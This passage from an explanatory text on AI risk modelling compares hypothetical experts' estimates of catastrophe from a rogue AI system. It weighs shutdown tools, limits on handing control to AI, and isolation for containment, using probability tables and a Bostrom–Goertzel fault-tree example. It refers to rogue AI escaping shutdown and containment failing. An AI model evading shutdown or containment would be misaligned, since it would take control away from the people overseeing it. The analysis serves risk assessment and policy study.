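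Jackson and colleagues add that when models with different assumptions produce different results, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most. Similar results justify more confidence, but only if the models are reasonably independent.

They also argue that models can disagree about the size of the risk and still agree on which measures reduce it most, and that this agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. The example of Ana, Ben and Carla shows when this holds. Better shutdown tools, as in the earlier example, halve the chance that nobody stops a rogue system. Suppose another measure limits how much control people hand over to AI, and halves the 8% risk that Ben sees outside the model.

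| | Risk now | With better shutdown tools | With limits on handing over control | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Carla | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Ben | 10% | 9% | 6% | 5% |

Ana and Carla disagree about the risk by a factor of three, but both would choose the shutdown tools. Both of their models multiply a series of steps, so halving any one step halves the total, whatever the other steps are. Ana and Ben agree about the risk but would choose different measures. Carla and Ben disagree about both the risk and the measures, so the workshop's point doesn't hold for them.

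Weighting rival models can fail even when experts share a structure, if a measure reduces one probability and raises another. Bostrom has favoured strict isolation for a superintelligence project, while Goertzel thinks an AI system is safer if it interacts with many people. Baum and colleagues explain that isolation makes containment more likely to work but may stop the system from learning human values.

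Suppose isolation lowers the chance of containment failure to 40% in both Bostrom's and Goertzel's versions of the fault tree. Suppose it also raises the chance of unsafe goals from 90% to 95% in Bostrom's version, where learning human values was unlikely to work anyway, and from 40% to 70% in Goertzel's. The total risk then falls from 51% to 36% on Bostrom's figures but rises from 10% to 14% on Goertzel's.

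A government may need to weight the models even if it keeps them separate. If it can afford both measures in the table, Ana and Ben will each expect a risk of 5%, so it doesn't matter which of them is right. If it can afford only one, and these are the only two models it takes seriously, the shutdown tools reduce the average risk more unless Ben's model has at least a 62.5% chance of being right. A government that chooses one measure to minimize risk is therefore implicitly taking a position on the weights.
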